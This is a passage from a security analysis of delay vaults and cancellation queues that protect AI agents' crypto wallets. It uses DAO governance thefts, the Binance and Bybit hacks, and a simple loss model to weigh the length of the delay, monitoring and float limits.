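A paid service can keep staff on duty all night, but Swambo and colleagues warn that a thief could bribe it and that it learns about its clients' finances. They suggest hiring several services that don't know about each other, which makes bribery harder but shares the owner's information more widely. O'Beirne and Sanders describe a more private option, in which the owner gives the service a filter that matches the owner's coins and some belonging to strangers. The service then sends some false alarms, and the owner has to sort them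 out and cancel transfers when necessary.

Most of an automatic program's cancellations would probably be mistakes. If an agent queues 20 legitimate transfers a week and the program wrongly cancels 2% of them, that makes about 21 false cancellations a year, while a real theft might happen once in several years. With the Delay Modifier, each mistake makes the agent wait again, while a mistaken recovery can empty a Bitcoin vault. Automatic cancellation therefore suits an Ethereum queue better. Even there, it's best kept for clear violations, such as an attempt to change the wallet's owners, with people judging the rest.

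### When the canceller is hostile

Someone who steals the power to cancel can block every queued withdrawal, even if they can't take the money. They could demand a ransom, as with the recursive Bitcoin vault. Swambo and Poinsot add that someone might halt a company's withdrawals to profit from a bet on the market's reaction. An attacker may not need to steal anything, since Swambo points out that a threatening message could frighten the owner into moving everything to cold storage.

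A canceller can do less damage if it can stop a transfer but never redirect it. Quantus limits its guardians this way, and BIP 345 comes close with its fixed recovery address. The Delay Modifier is less suitable for an outside canceller such as a monitoring service, because the key that can skip a transfer can also remove the delay. OpenZeppelin's delayed executor lets a developer grant the power to cancel and nothing else.

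This limit doesn't stop a hostile canceller from blocking payments forever, so the owner also needs a way to replace the canceller. Optimism's rising signature threshold partly solves this problem for a group, because one stolen key can't keep cancelling. Bitkey settles the dispute through the customer's email address or phone number. According to Bitkey's *I received a notification that my recovery attempt was canceled*, a customer can restart the recovery and enter a code, after which nobody can cancel it without access to that email account or phone number. But a thief who has taken over the customer's email, for example, can keep blocking recoveries.

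An agent's vault could instead use a slower route. For example, withdrawals might wait 24 hours, while the owner holds an offline key that can replace the canceller after seven days. The canceller must not be able to cancel its own replacement, or the owner could never remove it. Even with this rule, a hostile canceller could block payments for about a week after the owner asked to replace it.

The seven-day delay is there in case a thief steals the offline key. The thief would have to wait a week to remove an honest canceller and another day to withdraw the money. Meanwhile, the owner could send everything to the recovery address, as long as the canceller can't block transfers to that address and the thief can't use the stolen key to change it.

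An owner who uses a Safe with a Delay Modifier may not need this slower route, because the human owners' transactions skip the queue. This helps only if the hostile canceller holds too few of the Safe's keys to act as its owner.

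## What happens when nobody is watching?

If nobody cancels a queued transfer, it goes through, so a delay vault that nobody watches only postpones a theft. An owner who can't check the queue during every delay period should require approval for large transfers instead, even though the agent will then sometimes miss payment deadlines.

The best evidence comes from DAOs (decentralised autonomous organisations), groups that hold shared money and vote on a blockchain about how to use it. A member submits a proposal containing the instructions to carry out, and anyone can read it while voting is open. Thieves have submitted proposals that gave them a DAO's money, and some were public for days before they took effect.

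### Beanstalk, April 2022

Beanstalk, an Ethereum project with a stablecoin called Bean, lost about $77 million on Sunday, April 17, 2022. The attacker had submitted two proposals the day before. Under an emergency rule, a proposal could take effect after one day if two thirds of the votes supported it (gmhacker.eth, *Hack Analysis*). When the day was up, the attacker took out a flash loan of about $1 billion, which must be repaid within the same transaction. In that transaction, the attacker bought enough votes to pass the proposals, emptied Beanstalk's pools and repaid the lenders. *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (Morris, 2022) gives a larger figure because it also counts stolen Beans, which the team later destroyed.

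The team had seen the proposals before the theft. At Beanstalk's town hall on the day of the theft, its three creators said these were the first proposals the developers hadn't known about in advance, and that they had seemed "a little bit weird". The published code for one proposal donated 250,000 Beans to Ukraine. The creators thought the other was a duplicate, and they trusted the voting system to stop any attack. After the theft, the development team, Beanstalk Farms (2022), shut off voting and paused the project, which the creators presumably could also have done on Saturday.

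Checking the vote count wouldn't have helped, because the attacker had few votes until the final transaction. Someone would have had to read the second proposal's instructions and be suspicious enough to act.

### Synthetify, October 2023

Nobody seems to have been watching at Synthetify, an exchange on Solana. Its DAO had been inactive since December 2022, according to *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs by Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024). An attacker bought more voting tokens than the three largest holders had, then submitted more than 20 junk proposals over two months. Each was open to votes for seven days, and only the attacker voted. On October 17, 2023, the attacker used a proposal with hidden malicious code to take about $230,000.

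*How to Hack a DAO*, an analysis of the theft by the security firm Neodyme, describes the junk proposals as a way "to test the waters" and says the final proposal looked like more of them. Blockworks' *DAO on Solana loses $230K after ‘attack proposal’ goes unnoticed* counts only ten proposals, nine of them empty, but agrees that members noticed too late. By then the money had gone to Tornado Cash, a service that hides where funds came from.

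A longer window would probably have made no difference, since the attacker had already confirmed that weeks could pass without anyone looking. Solana's co-founder Anatoly Yakovenko suggested that DAOs appoint councils with a veto. When Blockworks asked how a council could veto something it hadn't noticed, Yakovenko said DAOs should "pay the council to pay attention."

### BonkDAO, July 2026

BonkDAO, which manages money for a Solana token called BONK, lost about $20 million through a proposal that had been public for six days. According to Rekt's *BonkDAO*, the attacker submitted it on June 30 under a title that suggested reform and included an instruction to send 4.4 trillion BONK to the attacker's wallet. The attacker gathered enough votes to pass it over the weekend of July 4 and 5. Voting closed at 09:42 UTC on Monday, and the money left immediately because the DAO had set no delay after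 a vote. A few people had probably understood the proposal, since holders of about 711 million BONK voted against it, but the attacker had 882 billion.

The audit firm QuillAudits recommends delaying any transfer from a DAO's treasury by 24 to 72 hours and requiring a second signature on large ones. The delay might have saved BonkDAO, since the attacker's sudden majority was easier to notice than the proposal. But Neodyme warns that a delay after a vote does little unless someone can still cancel the transfer.

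A similar attack on hyUSD, a token run through the Reserve protocol, failed earlier in the year. Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) reports that the token's DAO had been dormant for over a year, but a monitoring program alerted Reserve's developers as soon as the proposal appeared. The developers rallied token holders on Telegram, and the attacker gave up within 24 hours. Only about $80,000 and some staked tokens were at risk, and Hypernative has a reason to publicise the case because it sells the monitoring program. Still, the case suggests that a dormant DAO can survive an attack if one outsider is paid to monitor it.

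### What carries over to an agent's wallet

These were governance queues, and no theft from an agent's delay vault appears to have happened this way. An unwatched vault would be easier to rob in one way, because a thief who controls the agent doesn't need to gather votes as a DAO's attacker does. The transfer will go through unless somebody objects.

A wallet's owner, however, has more reason to check the queue than a DAO member does. Feichtinger and colleagues studied 26 DAOs and found that only 5% of all voting tokens were used in an average vote. Most members of a dying DAO also have little left to lose. Someone with 40,000 USDC in a vault and 20 queued transfers a week can read every transfer.

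The closest match to Synthetify is a forgotten agent, such as a trading experiment from last year that still holds money. A thief could queue a few tiny transfers, see that nobody cancels them, and then queue the rest. An owner who retires an agent should empty its vault the same day.

Beanstalk is a warning to owners who do look at pending transfers. They should check what each transfer does and cancel any they don't understand.

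### Execute, expire or wait for approval

An owner can choose what silence means.

| Default | If nobody responds to a theft | If nobody responds to an honest payment |
|---|---|---|
| Execute after the window | The thief gets the money | The payment arrives late |
| Expire unless a person confirms by a deadline | The money stays, and the request lapses | The agent has to ask again |
| Wait for approval, with no deadline | The money stays, and the request stays open | The payment waits until someone signs |

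The Delay Modifier's optional expiry date doesn't block a theft by default when nobody is watching, because a thief will execute the transfer within seconds of the cooldown ending. Expiry protects against a theft in progress only if the agent needs a person to complete the transfer.

Safe's *Human approval for AI agent actions* describes a setup with the third default. In its example, the agent and two people each hold a key to a Safe, and any two of the three keys can make a payment. The agent signs a payment and sends it to Safe's transaction service, and it appears in the wallet app, where one of the people must also sign it. A thief who takes over the agent can sign any number of transfers, but none goes through until a person signs too. The thief then has to deceive that person, as Drift's attackers deceived two members of its council.

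Safe says that collecting approvals can take "minutes or hours". In a separate overview of its setups for agents, Safe ranks the approval setup as the most secure but not the fastest, and offers a spending limit for agents that need speed. Safe also describes a setup in which several agents approve each other's payments. That would work when no person is available, but if the agents run on the same model, an attack that tricks one agent may also trick the others.

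Requests without a deadline can pile up. Suppose an owner returns from two weeks away to 40 unsigned requests, one of them from a thief. The owner may well sign them all at once. With a three-day deadline, only requests from the last three days would be left, and the agent would have to repeat any older request that still mattered. For routine payments, letting requests expire therefore seems better than leaving them open indefinitely.

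For most owners, it is probably best to let smaller queued transfers execute by default and require approval for larger ones. The threshold should be the amount the owner could bear to lose over a weekend when nobody looked. Like the limit on the float, it must apply to a running total, in this case the sum of all queued transfers.

### When the owner never answers

Requiring approval has the opposite weakness, which is that it can block a necessary payment when the owner is away. Suppose an agent has borrowed money against some ether and must add 5,000 USDC of collateral by Sunday night, or the lender's contract will sell the ether. If the payment needs the owner's signature and the owner can't be reached, the agent can do nothing. If the payment instead executed automatically after a 24-hour delay, the agent could queue it on Saturday morning and meet the deadline.

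The owner could avoid this problem by putting the lender's contract on the allowlist for payments up to the size of the debt. A thief would gain nothing by topping up the agent's loan, as long as only the vault can take the collateral back out.

In Safe's two-of-three example, if one of the two people dies, the other can still approve payments with the agent. If both die and nobody else has their keys, the agent can't move anything alone, and the money is stuck for good. Safe advises having more signers than the threshold requires, and also suggests three-of-five and five-of-seven setups. With three of five, the agent and any two of four people can pay, so the wallet still works if two of them die.

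A group can get stuck even while its members are alive, as happened at Abracadabra, a DAO that once held over $6 billion. It put its closure to a vote in September 2026, and shortly before the deadline only two votes had come in (Harrison, 2026, *Abracadabra blames hacks for shutdown amid ‘looting’ claims*). The closure passed on the second attempt, after the DAO had cut the minimum number of voting tokens from 3 billion to 300 million. Those 300 million tokens were worth only about $26,000 (Harrison, 2026, *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol*), so anyone willing to spend that much could have met the new minimum alone. An owner who lowers a Safe's threshold from two signatures to one before a holiday, so that the agent can keep working, takes a similar but worse risk, because any one signer can then approve a transaction alone.

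A vault that executes withdrawals by default doesn't get stuck, but after the owner dies it will keep making whatever payments the agent queues, because nobody is there to object. Safe's recovery feature also treats silence as consent, but it lets a chosen relative take over if the owners don't object. The relative needs only their own key, which a thief would have to get hold of to exploit the owners' silence. Treating silence as consent is much safer when the money or control goes to someone the owner chose in advance.

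### A compromise on Friday evening

Suppose a vault holds 40,000 USDC and executes queued transfers by default. The agent can spend another $500 in any 24 hours without delay. The owner checks the queue only at 09:00 on weekdays. At 18:00 on Friday, a thief takes over the agent and queues a transfer of all 40,000 USDC.

| | 12-hour window | 72-hour window |
|---|---|---|
| The transfer can execute | 06:00 on Saturday | 18:00 on Monday |
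| The owner sees it | 09:00 on Monday, 51 hours too late | 09:00 on Monday, with nine hours left |
| Loss from the vault | 40,000 USDC | Nothing, if the owner cancels |
| Loss from the float by Monday at 09:00 | $1,500 | $1,500 |

The longer window protects the vault here only because of when the thief struck. A thief who knew the owner's routine would queue the transfer at 09:05 on Friday, just after the owner had looked. It could execute at 09:05 on Monday, so the owner would have five minutes that morning to notice and cancel it. If Monday were a public holiday, the owner wouldn't look until Tuesday, and even the Friday evening theft would succeed.

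The 12-hour window is weak during the week as well. This owner has a chance to stop a theft only if the thief queues the transfer between 21:00 and 09:00 before a weekday check. That covers 60 of the week's 168 hours, or 36%. A 24-hour window covers 120 hours, or 71%.

This owner would need a window of about five days to be safe over a long weekend. Checking the queue on weekends and holidays too would be much less disruptive. The longest gap between checks would fall from four days to one, and a 36-hour window would then always leave at least 12 hours to cancel. Few agents could work with a five-day delay on large payments, but most owners can check the queue once a day or pay someone else to do it.

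### Proof that a watcher is alive

A crashed watcher program sends no alerts, which looks to the owner the same as a week with nothing to report. One remedy is for the watcher to send a signed signal to the vault's contract at regular intervals. The contract stores the time of the latest signal and blocks all queued transfers if that signal is too old. Optimism's fallback owner can similarly test whether a Safe's owners are still active, but that test doesn't show whether anyone is reading the queue.

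The maximum age of the signal has to be shorter than the window. Suppose the window is 12 hours and a signal counts for 24. The watcher sends one at 09:00 on Friday and then crashes. The thief queues a transfer at 18:00 and executes it at 06:00 on Saturday, three hours before the signal expires. If signals counted for only six hours, the thief would need one sent at midnight or later, when the transfer had already been in the queue for six hours. In general, with a window W and a maximum age A, a transfer can execute only if the watcher sent a signal at least

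W − A

after someone queued it. If A is longer than W, this number is negative and the check proves nothing.

Automatic suspension also makes attacking the watcher less useful to a thief, because knocking it offline stops the thief's own transfer instead of making the theft easier. The drawback is that every watcher crash delays the agent's large payments, so the owner should let the float keep working during a suspension.

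If a watcher is down from Friday evening to Monday morning, every transfer queued on Friday will have passed its delay when the signal returns, and a thief could execute one within seconds. The contract should restart the delay on those transfers. If it can't, the owner should check the queue before switching the watcher back on.

A watcher's signal shows only that a program is running. In the Friday example, the watcher could have signalled every hour and sent alerts all weekend to a phone that the owner had left at work. If only the owner can cancel, the signal should come from the owner, with a key that the agent can't use. A signal from the owner still wouldn't have saved Beanstalk, because its creators were paying attention but misjudged what they saw.

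Owners can adapt a better test from Synthetify's attacker. An owner asks a colleague to queue a strange but harmless transfer at an unannounced time, such as a Saturday night, and sees whether anyone cancels it. If nobody does, the owner has found the gap in monitoring before a thief does. The miss costs almost nothing if the transfer is small and goes to the owner's recovery address.

### More watchers

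Even when many people can keep watch, few may do so. BonkDAO had about 18,000 members, and Rekt reports that seven wallets decided the vote. Each member could reasonably assume that somebody else had read the proposal. A team that shares an agent's vault should therefore name one person to check pending withdrawals each day, including weekends.

Sometimes an outsider notices the threat. In August 2026, the crypto exchange Binance reported that its own monitoring had caught a proposal to take over a DAO's $1.2 million treasury with fewer than 48 hours left (Faridi, 2026, *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*).

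In November 2023, an attacker used a governance proposal to target Indexed Finance, an inactive project. Blockworks' *Blackmail thwarts $90K ‘hostile governance attack’ on DAO* reports a claim that the person who revealed the attack had first demanded 40% of the money from the attacker. After a public appeal, members defeated the proposal by a margin worth about $90. A second attacker appeared within a week, and Feichtinger and colleagues say the team paid that one about $10,000 to withdraw. The owner of an agent's wallet can't rely on a stranger to reveal an attack, so the owner needs at least one watcher who is responsible for checking the wallet.

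### Old transfers in the queue

An approved transfer that nobody executes can become dangerous later. Neodyme describes a developer who wins a DAO's approval for a $20,000 payment designed to fail. The developer blames a mistyped address and gets approval for a second payment. After receiving it, the developer fixes the fault in the first payment and collects another $20,000. Neodyme proposes making approved payments expire after a set time, such as a day.

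An agent's vault could pay the same bill twice without any fraud. Suppose a payment of 40,000 USDC fails on a Delay Modifier because the Safe is 10,000 short. The supplier complains, so the owner tops up the Safe and pays the supplier directly. A month later, the next customer's money brings the Safe above 40,000, and anyone, including the supplier, can still execute the original payment. The owner could have prevented this by skipping the failed payment at the time. An expiry period of a day or two would have prevented it even if the owner forgot.

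## How much theft does a delay prevent?

A 24-hour delay could prevent most of the loss when a thief takes over an agent, if someone is watching the queue and recognises the theft. That estimate is based on a simple model and the timing of past thefts, because no published study appears to measure how much theft delays prevent from agents' wallets.

### A model of the loss

The loss an owner should expect from one compromise is

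F + (V − F) × P(T > D),

where V is the total funds, F is the float and D is the length of the window. T is the time from the moment the thief queues a transfer to a confirmed cancellation, so P(T > D) is the chance that the cancellation comes too late. The thief always gets the float, but gets the rest only if the canceller loses the race.

Suppose a wallet holds $100,000 and has a float of $3,000. There is a 5% chance that nobody is watching, in which case no cancellation ever comes. Otherwise, the response time follows an exponential distribution with an average of two hours, which means that the canceller is as likely to respond in the next minute as in any later one, however long they have already taken. Half of these responses come within 83 minutes, but one in 20 takes more than six hours. With D in hours,

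P(T > D) = 0.05 + 0.95 × e^(−D/2).

For a one-hour window this is 0.626, and the expected loss is 3,000 + 97,000 × 0.626, or about $63,700.

| Window | Chance that the cancellation is too late | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $100,000 |
| 1 hour | 62.6% | $63,700 |
| 4 hours | 17.9% | $20,300 |
| 8 hours | 6.7% | $9,500 |
| 12 hours | 5.2% | $8,100 |
| 24 hours | 5.0% | $7,850 |
| 48 hours | 5.0% | $7,850 |

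The first eight hours of delay save about $90,500, the next 16 save about $1,700, and the second day saves 57 cents. By the second day, a canceller who is watching has almost certainly acted. The remaining loss is the $3,000 float and 5% of the other $97,000, and a longer delay doesn't reduce either amount.

With a 24-hour window, about 95 owners in 100 would lose $3,000 and the other five would lose everything, for an average loss of $7,850. Reducing the chance that nobody is watching from 5% to 1% would lower the average to $3,970, and cutting the float from $3,000 to $1,000 would lower it to $5,950.

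### Sleep, weekends and a thief who picks the time

People don't respond at a constant rate, because they sleep. Suppose the thief strikes just as the owner goes to bed, so the owner sees nothing for eight hours and then takes two hours on average to respond. With a 12-hour window, the expected loss rises from $8,100 to $20,300. With a 24-hour window, it rises by only about $30. A 12-hour window is therefore much worse than a 24-hour one against a thief who chooses when to strike, although the two look nearly equal in the table.

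Some thieves time their attacks for when staff are away. *Demystifying the North Korean Threat*, by the security researcher samczsun, describes how hackers inside the Bank of Bangladesh's network in 2016 waited until Thursday evening, when the bank closed for its weekend, and then sent 36 transfer requests to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. When the Bank of Bangladesh reopened and tried to stop the payments, the receiving bank in the Philippines had closed for Chinese New Year. The hackers stole $81 million of the $1 billion they sought, according to TRM Labs' *The Bybit Hack*. The payments took a day or more to go through, but the people who could have stopped them were not at work for much of that time.

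The model also assumes that absent owners never return, so it understates the benefit of long windows. Suppose in three of the five cases the owner is away for the weekend and will cancel the transfer on Monday morning. A 72-hour window would prevent those three thefts, and the expected loss would fall from $7,850 to about $4,940.

### The Binance theft

The two-hour average in the model is a guess. Figures on how quickly victims respond are much scarcer than statistics on losses, such as TRM Labs' count of $2.9 billion stolen in nearly 150 incidents in 2025 (The Straits Times, *Gone in 20 minutes, how the biggest heist in crypto history unfolded*, 2026). The best evidence on response times therefore comes from individual thefts whose timing investigators have reconstructed.

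The largest of these was on October 29, 2026, when thieves stole about $6.36 billion from the exchange Binance across ten blockchains. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* attributes the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean group, and North Korea denies involvement. The thieves had compromised an engineer's computer in September through a fake job interview. They then used Binance's internal AI tool to reach two more engineers, and used stolen credentials to reach the service that signs transfers.

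The thieves emptied Binance 14, Binance's biggest Ethereum hot wallet, using EIP-7702, a feature that lets an ordinary wallet authorise a program to control it. The authorisation works only if it carries the wallet's current transaction number, which kept changing as the wallet paid customers. The thieves therefore submitted fifty authorisations with consecutive numbers (Donnelly 2026, *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*). One matched, and they then took about $2.5 billion in a single transaction.

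| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20:05 | The first stolen funds leave Binance |
| 20:20 | The thieves gain control of Binance 14 |
| 20:24 | They sweep about $2.5 billion out of it |
| 20:26 | An outside monitoring company's system raises an alarm |
| 20:38 | An outside researcher contacts Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT |
| 20:41 | The thieves start taking 823 million USDC from a second account |
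| 21:01 | Tether freezes 971 million USDT |
| 21:04 | Circle, which issues USDC, freezes 823 million USDC |
| 21:44 | The thieves sweep more than $200 million in new deposits from Binance 14 |
| 23:56 | The last unauthorised transfer confirms |
| 00:10 | Binance finishes revoking the malicious authorisation |

Most of the money left in about 20 minutes. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), which relays TRM Labs' times, puts Tether's first large freeze 37 minutes after the main sweep. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) puts the start of the freezes 13 minutes later than that. The earlier time seems more likely, because Chowdhary's *Inside the hour that froze $2.3 billion* (2026) reports that the freezes began less than 30 minutes after the researcher's message at 20:38.

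The response time depends on whether it is measured to the alarm or to the revocation of the authorisation. The alarm at 20:26 came from Blockaid, a security company whose report appears in translation in FintecDaily's *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026). Blockaid's system detected the theft 1 minute and 55 seconds after the main sweep and took 11 minutes to work out how the thieves had done it, but Blockaid could not stop the theft. The step most like a cancellation was Binance's revocation of the authorisation, four hours and five minutes after the first theft.

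*Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that Binance's staff received an alert during those four hours, after almost $400 million had gone, but another $1.4 billion in bitcoin left while they were investigating. Suspending withdrawals didn't stop the thieves, because their authorisation bypassed the normal withdrawal system. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that Binance had to invent a procedure for revoking that authorisation, because no single key could do so immediately. A delay vault's contract already has a cancel function, so a canceller who has practised using it should need far less time.

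Drift's team took more than two hours to respond to a theft that lasted about 12 minutes, and AIXBT's may have taken much longer. In the model, raising the average response time from two hours to four has the same effect as halving the window. The expected loss would then be about $79,600 with a one-hour window and $8,100 with a 24-hour one. A 24-hour window therefore leaves plenty of room for error in the guess about response times, unlike a one-hour window.

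### Would a delay have saved Binance's money?

Based on timing alone, a 24-hour window would have left Binance about 20 hours to spare, but Binance could not have put one on these wallets. Donnelly points out that customers want their withdrawals quickly, so exchanges keep money in hot wallets that can pay without human involvement. The Binance 14 wallet alone had made 18.9 million outgoing transactions.

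In the model, a hot wallet is all float, so F equals V. The second part of the formula is then zero, and the thief gets everything however long the window is. A delay could have helped only if Binance had kept less money in its hot wallets and more in a delay vault. For example, if Binance 14 had held $500 million and a vault had held the other $2 billion, the thieves would have had to queue a transfer for the $2 billion and wait. Only Binance knows whether it could have paid its customers on time with $500 million.

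The case for a delay is stronger for the second account, which held USDC. According to Donnelly, the account's only rule was that Binance 14 alone could move the money. Once the thieves controlled Binance 14, they took 780 million USDC and then another 43 million. By then Blockaid's customers had had access to the alarm for up to 15 minutes, and Circle froze the same amount 23 minutes after the first of these transfers. A delay of even a few hours, with a canceller that didn't depend on Binance 14, would very probably have kept this money in the account.

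An agent's owner can easily create the same weakness by using a vault that accepts orders from the agent's everyday wallet and has no delay of its own. Keeping funds at this second address adds no protection.

The theft also came close to testing a very short delay. The malicious authorisation was visible on the blockchain for 3 minutes and 24 seconds before the thieves used it, and nobody revoked it. During about 37 hours of preparation, the thieves had also rehearsed in public with their own wallets, moving a few dollars each time. Blockaid, which sells programs that respond automatically, argues that a company watching its own wallets could have responded in those three minutes. An automatic program might have managed it, but Binance's staff could not have, because they needed hours to find a way to revoke the authorisation.

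Blockaid concluded that the thieves had stolen a private key. Binance, which is better placed to know, says in its *Security Incident Update* that it found no evidence of key theft and that the intruder submitted unauthorised withdrawals through a compromised service. Even if an agent's key is never stolen, someone who controls the software that requests signatures can take the money, so the delay has to apply to transfers with valid signatures too.

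### Bybit and thefts that look routine

Bybit, another exchange, lost about $1.5 billion in ether and related tokens on February 21, 2025. The money came from a cold wallet, which exchanges use for storage rather than customer withdrawals, so a delay there would have been much less disruptive than one on Binance's hot wallets.

SEAL 911, an emergency group of security researchers outside Bybit, quickly noticed that more than $1 billion had moved from the cold wallet to a new address. samczsun, who was part of the group, writes that Bybit's team confirmed within minutes that this was not routine maintenance. The researchers had reached the same conclusion on their own because the wallet had switched from Safe's published code to a new contract with unpublished code.

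A day's delay might not have saved the money. The researchers noticed the theft because the money moved, and during a delay they would have seen only a queued transaction that Bybit's own staff had just signed. The staff believed they were moving funds from the cold wallet to a hot one, as they regularly did, but the thieves had tampered with Safe's website, and the transaction handed over control of the cold wallet.

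If someone at Bybit had reviewed the queue through the same website, they would probably have seen the same harmless-looking transfer and let it proceed. To catch the theft, they would have had to decode the instruction with other software and notice that it replaced the wallet's code. So Cuesta Cañada's view that a timelock could likely have prevented this theft seems right only if the delay includes an independent check. With such a check, 24 hours would have been ample, since the researchers needed only minutes once they knew where to look.

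A thief can also provoke the routine transfer that hides the theft. samczsun writes that in an attack on the exchange WazirX, the thieves used repeated deposits and withdrawals to run down its hot wallet until the engineers had to refill it. The engineers then signed a transaction they thought was the refill, but it gave the thieves their cold wallet. Someone who controls an agent could do much the same by spending the float until the owner tops it up. The owner would be expecting a large transfer out of the vault, so they would be less likely to question one.

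To include this kind of mistake in the model, suppose that watchers see every transfer but mistake 30% of thefts for honest payments. The chance that no one cancels a theft is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.30, or 33.5%, and the expected loss with a 24-hour window is about $35,500 instead of $7,850. A longer window would hardly change that figure, because someone who has already approved a transfer has no reason to look at it again. An owner with a one-day window would probably gain more from a better way of checking transfers than from any further delay.

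### How much comes back without a delay?

A delay saves less if victims can recover the money anyway. After the Binance theft, stablecoin issuers and others froze about $2.7 billion, or 42% of the total. After the Bybit theft, only about 3% was frozen. Novaknown attributes the difference to the kinds of assets stolen, since much of the money taken from Binance was in tokens that an issuer can freeze, while almost all of Bybit's was in ether.

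Thieves convert as many stablecoins as they can to escape a freeze. Chainalysis found that the Binance thieves swapped $325 million of stablecoins for $285 million of ether in nearly 20 minutes, accepting a 12% loss. They didn't have time to convert the rest. Hiding the origin of the money takes longer. TRM Labs found that at least $160 million from the Bybit theft had moved through illicit channels within 48 hours, and more than $400 million within five days.

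Slow laundering doesn't help much if the stolen coins have no issuer to freeze them. More than three weeks after the Binance theft, about $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the thieves, and Binance had not confirmed how much it had received back, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). Nobody could seize the money, even though its movements were public. Even when tokens can be frozen, a freeze only stops the thief from spending them and doesn't by itself return them to the owner.

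An agent that holds only stablecoins has some protection even without a vault, because the issuer can freeze stolen coins. Tether and Circle once acted within an hour, but that was in response to the largest crypto theft ever, and after a well-known researcher had contacted Tether directly. Someone who reports the loss of 40,000 USDC at 02:00 should expect to wait longer, and the thief would need only one swap, into a token that can't be frozen, to put the money out of reach. Cancelling a delayed withdrawal works for any token and leaves the money with its owner.

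### Thefts that a delay or limit has stopped

The most direct evidence that delays work comes from DAOs, whose voting periods give watchers time to notice an attack. Watchers caught the attacks on hyUSD's DAO and two others in time, but Beanstalk, Synthetify and BonkDAO lost their money. These six cases can't show how often a delay works, because people write about large or strange attacks, and an attack that someone quietly cancels on the first day may never become public.

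Wormhole, a bridge that moves tokens between blockchains, has a system closer to a delay vault. After thieves took about $320 million from the bridge in February 2022, Wormhole added a Governor, which limits the dollar value that can leave each blockchain in a rolling 24 hours. It also holds any single transfer above a set size for 24 hours, and the companies that run the bridge can drop a held transfer if they think it is malicious. There seems to be no public record of the Governor blocking a theft. It may have deterred some, but nobody can count those, and honest users with large transfers have had to wait.

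Ronin, another bridge, gives clearer evidence for limits than for delays. Thieves stole over $600 million from it in March 2022, and its team didn't notice for six days, so even a five-day delay would have run out too soon. On August 6, 2024, someone used a flaw in a new version of the bridge to withdraw about $12 million. Ronin's team said this was the most that could leave in one transaction, and that it paused the bridge about 40 minutes after spotting the first sign of trouble. The bridge held more than $850 million at the time. The $12 million left without any delay, and the hackers later returned it. In the model's terms, Ronin had a small F, and its limit capped the loss as a small float would for an agent's wallet.

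Banks have tried holds on a much larger scale. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a payment by up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. In October 2025, Singapore's main banks began to hold or reject transfers that would take more than half of a large account's balance within a day. No published estimate seems to separate the money these holds saved from the effect of the banks' other fraud controls. Even a good estimate would apply only partly to agents. Bank staff can phone the customer and often see where the money is going. But many scam victims insist on making the payment, which an agent's owner would rarely do.

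A wallet provider could supply the missing numbers for agents' wallets by publishing how many transfers its customers' agents queued, how many the customers cancelled, how many of those were thefts and how long each cancellation took. Until one does, owners can estimate their own T from unannounced test transfers, though a few successes are weak evidence. An owner who catches 20 tests in a row could still be missing as many as 14% of transfers, at the 95% confidence level. It would take 59 catches in a row to show, at the same level, that the chance of missing one is no more than the 5% in the model.

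## How much waiting can trading and payments bear?

An agent can usually wait days to pay an invoice, but it can't wait a day to pay for web data it needs now, and some trades stop being worth making within seconds. The owner can still keep a long delay on most of the money. One way is to delay withdrawals but not trades, so the agent can exchange tokens quickly while their value stays in the wallet. Another is to let the agent pay from a small balance with no delay, which the vault refills.

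| Task | Rough limit on the wait | How the owner can fit a delay around it |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for a web request | A few seconds | Pay from the float |
| Swapping tokens | Seconds for some strategies, a day for others | Let swaps inside the wallet skip the delay |
| Adding collateral to a loan | Minutes to days, depending on the loan | Exempt payments to the lender |
| Paying an invoice | Days or weeks | Queue the payment when the invoice arrives |
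| Moving savings | Weeks | Use the longest delay |

Invoices and savings can tolerate delays most easily. If an invoice is due in 30 days and the vault has a seven-day delay, an agent that queues the payment on the first day has 23 days to spare, enough to queue it again after a mistaken cancellation. Exchanges could also delay only some of their payments. Cui, Zhu and Tang (2026), in *Release-Bound Withdrawal Authorization for Bitcoin Custody*, built a prototype that pays small batches of withdrawals directly and can make large ones wait. On a private test network, direct payments confirmed in one block, while delayed ones took three blocks with a two-block delay and seven with a six-block delay.

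### Paying for web requests

Many agents pay for web requests through x402, a protocol named after the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". The server answers a request with a price, and the agent resends the request with a signed payment. A service called a facilitator then checks the payment and submits it to a blockchain.

According to documentation from the blockchain Avalanche, the whole process takes 1.5 to 2 seconds on its own network and 2 to 2.5 seconds on Base, a faster network built on Ethereum. On Ethereum itself it takes 15 to 20 minutes, most of which is the wait for finality. FluxA's *Open Deferred Payments (ODP)* reports averages of 4.4 to 4.9 seconds for the ordinary method on Base's test network, and about 0.3 seconds when the seller delivers first and collects the money later. FluxA makes the faster method, so it has a reason to show the ordinary one at its slowest,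 but its averages for the ordinary method are still under five seconds.

An agent that makes 40 paid requests one after another would spend about three minutes waiting at these speeds. If each payment had a three-minute delay, the job would take two hours, and with a 24-hour delay it would take 40 days.

A delay would also protect very little money per payment. Coinbase's *CDP Facilitator* reports more than 100 million transactions worth $28 million on Base and Solana, an average of about 28 cents. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) notes that nobody can reverse x402's basic type of payment once it executes, and that any refund is a separate payment. The owner therefore has to limit losses by keeping only a small float in the agent's wallet.

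### The price risk of waiting

A swap can wait longer than a web request, but its price may change in the meantime. Suppose a token has an annual volatility of 60%, which means that one standard deviation of its price change over a year is 60%. If the changes are independent from day to day, the standard deviation grows with the square root of time, so over 24 hours it is

60% × √(1/365) = 3.1%.

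| Delay | One standard deviation | On a $10,000 trade |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 0.14% | $14 |
| 1 hour | 0.64% | $64 |
| 24 hours | 3.1% | $314 |
| 7 days | 8.3% | $831 |

The price moves by more than these amounts about a third of the time. A move is roughly as likely to help the agent as to hurt it, so waiting costs little on average. An agent that rebalances savings once a month could probably accept a 24-hour delay.

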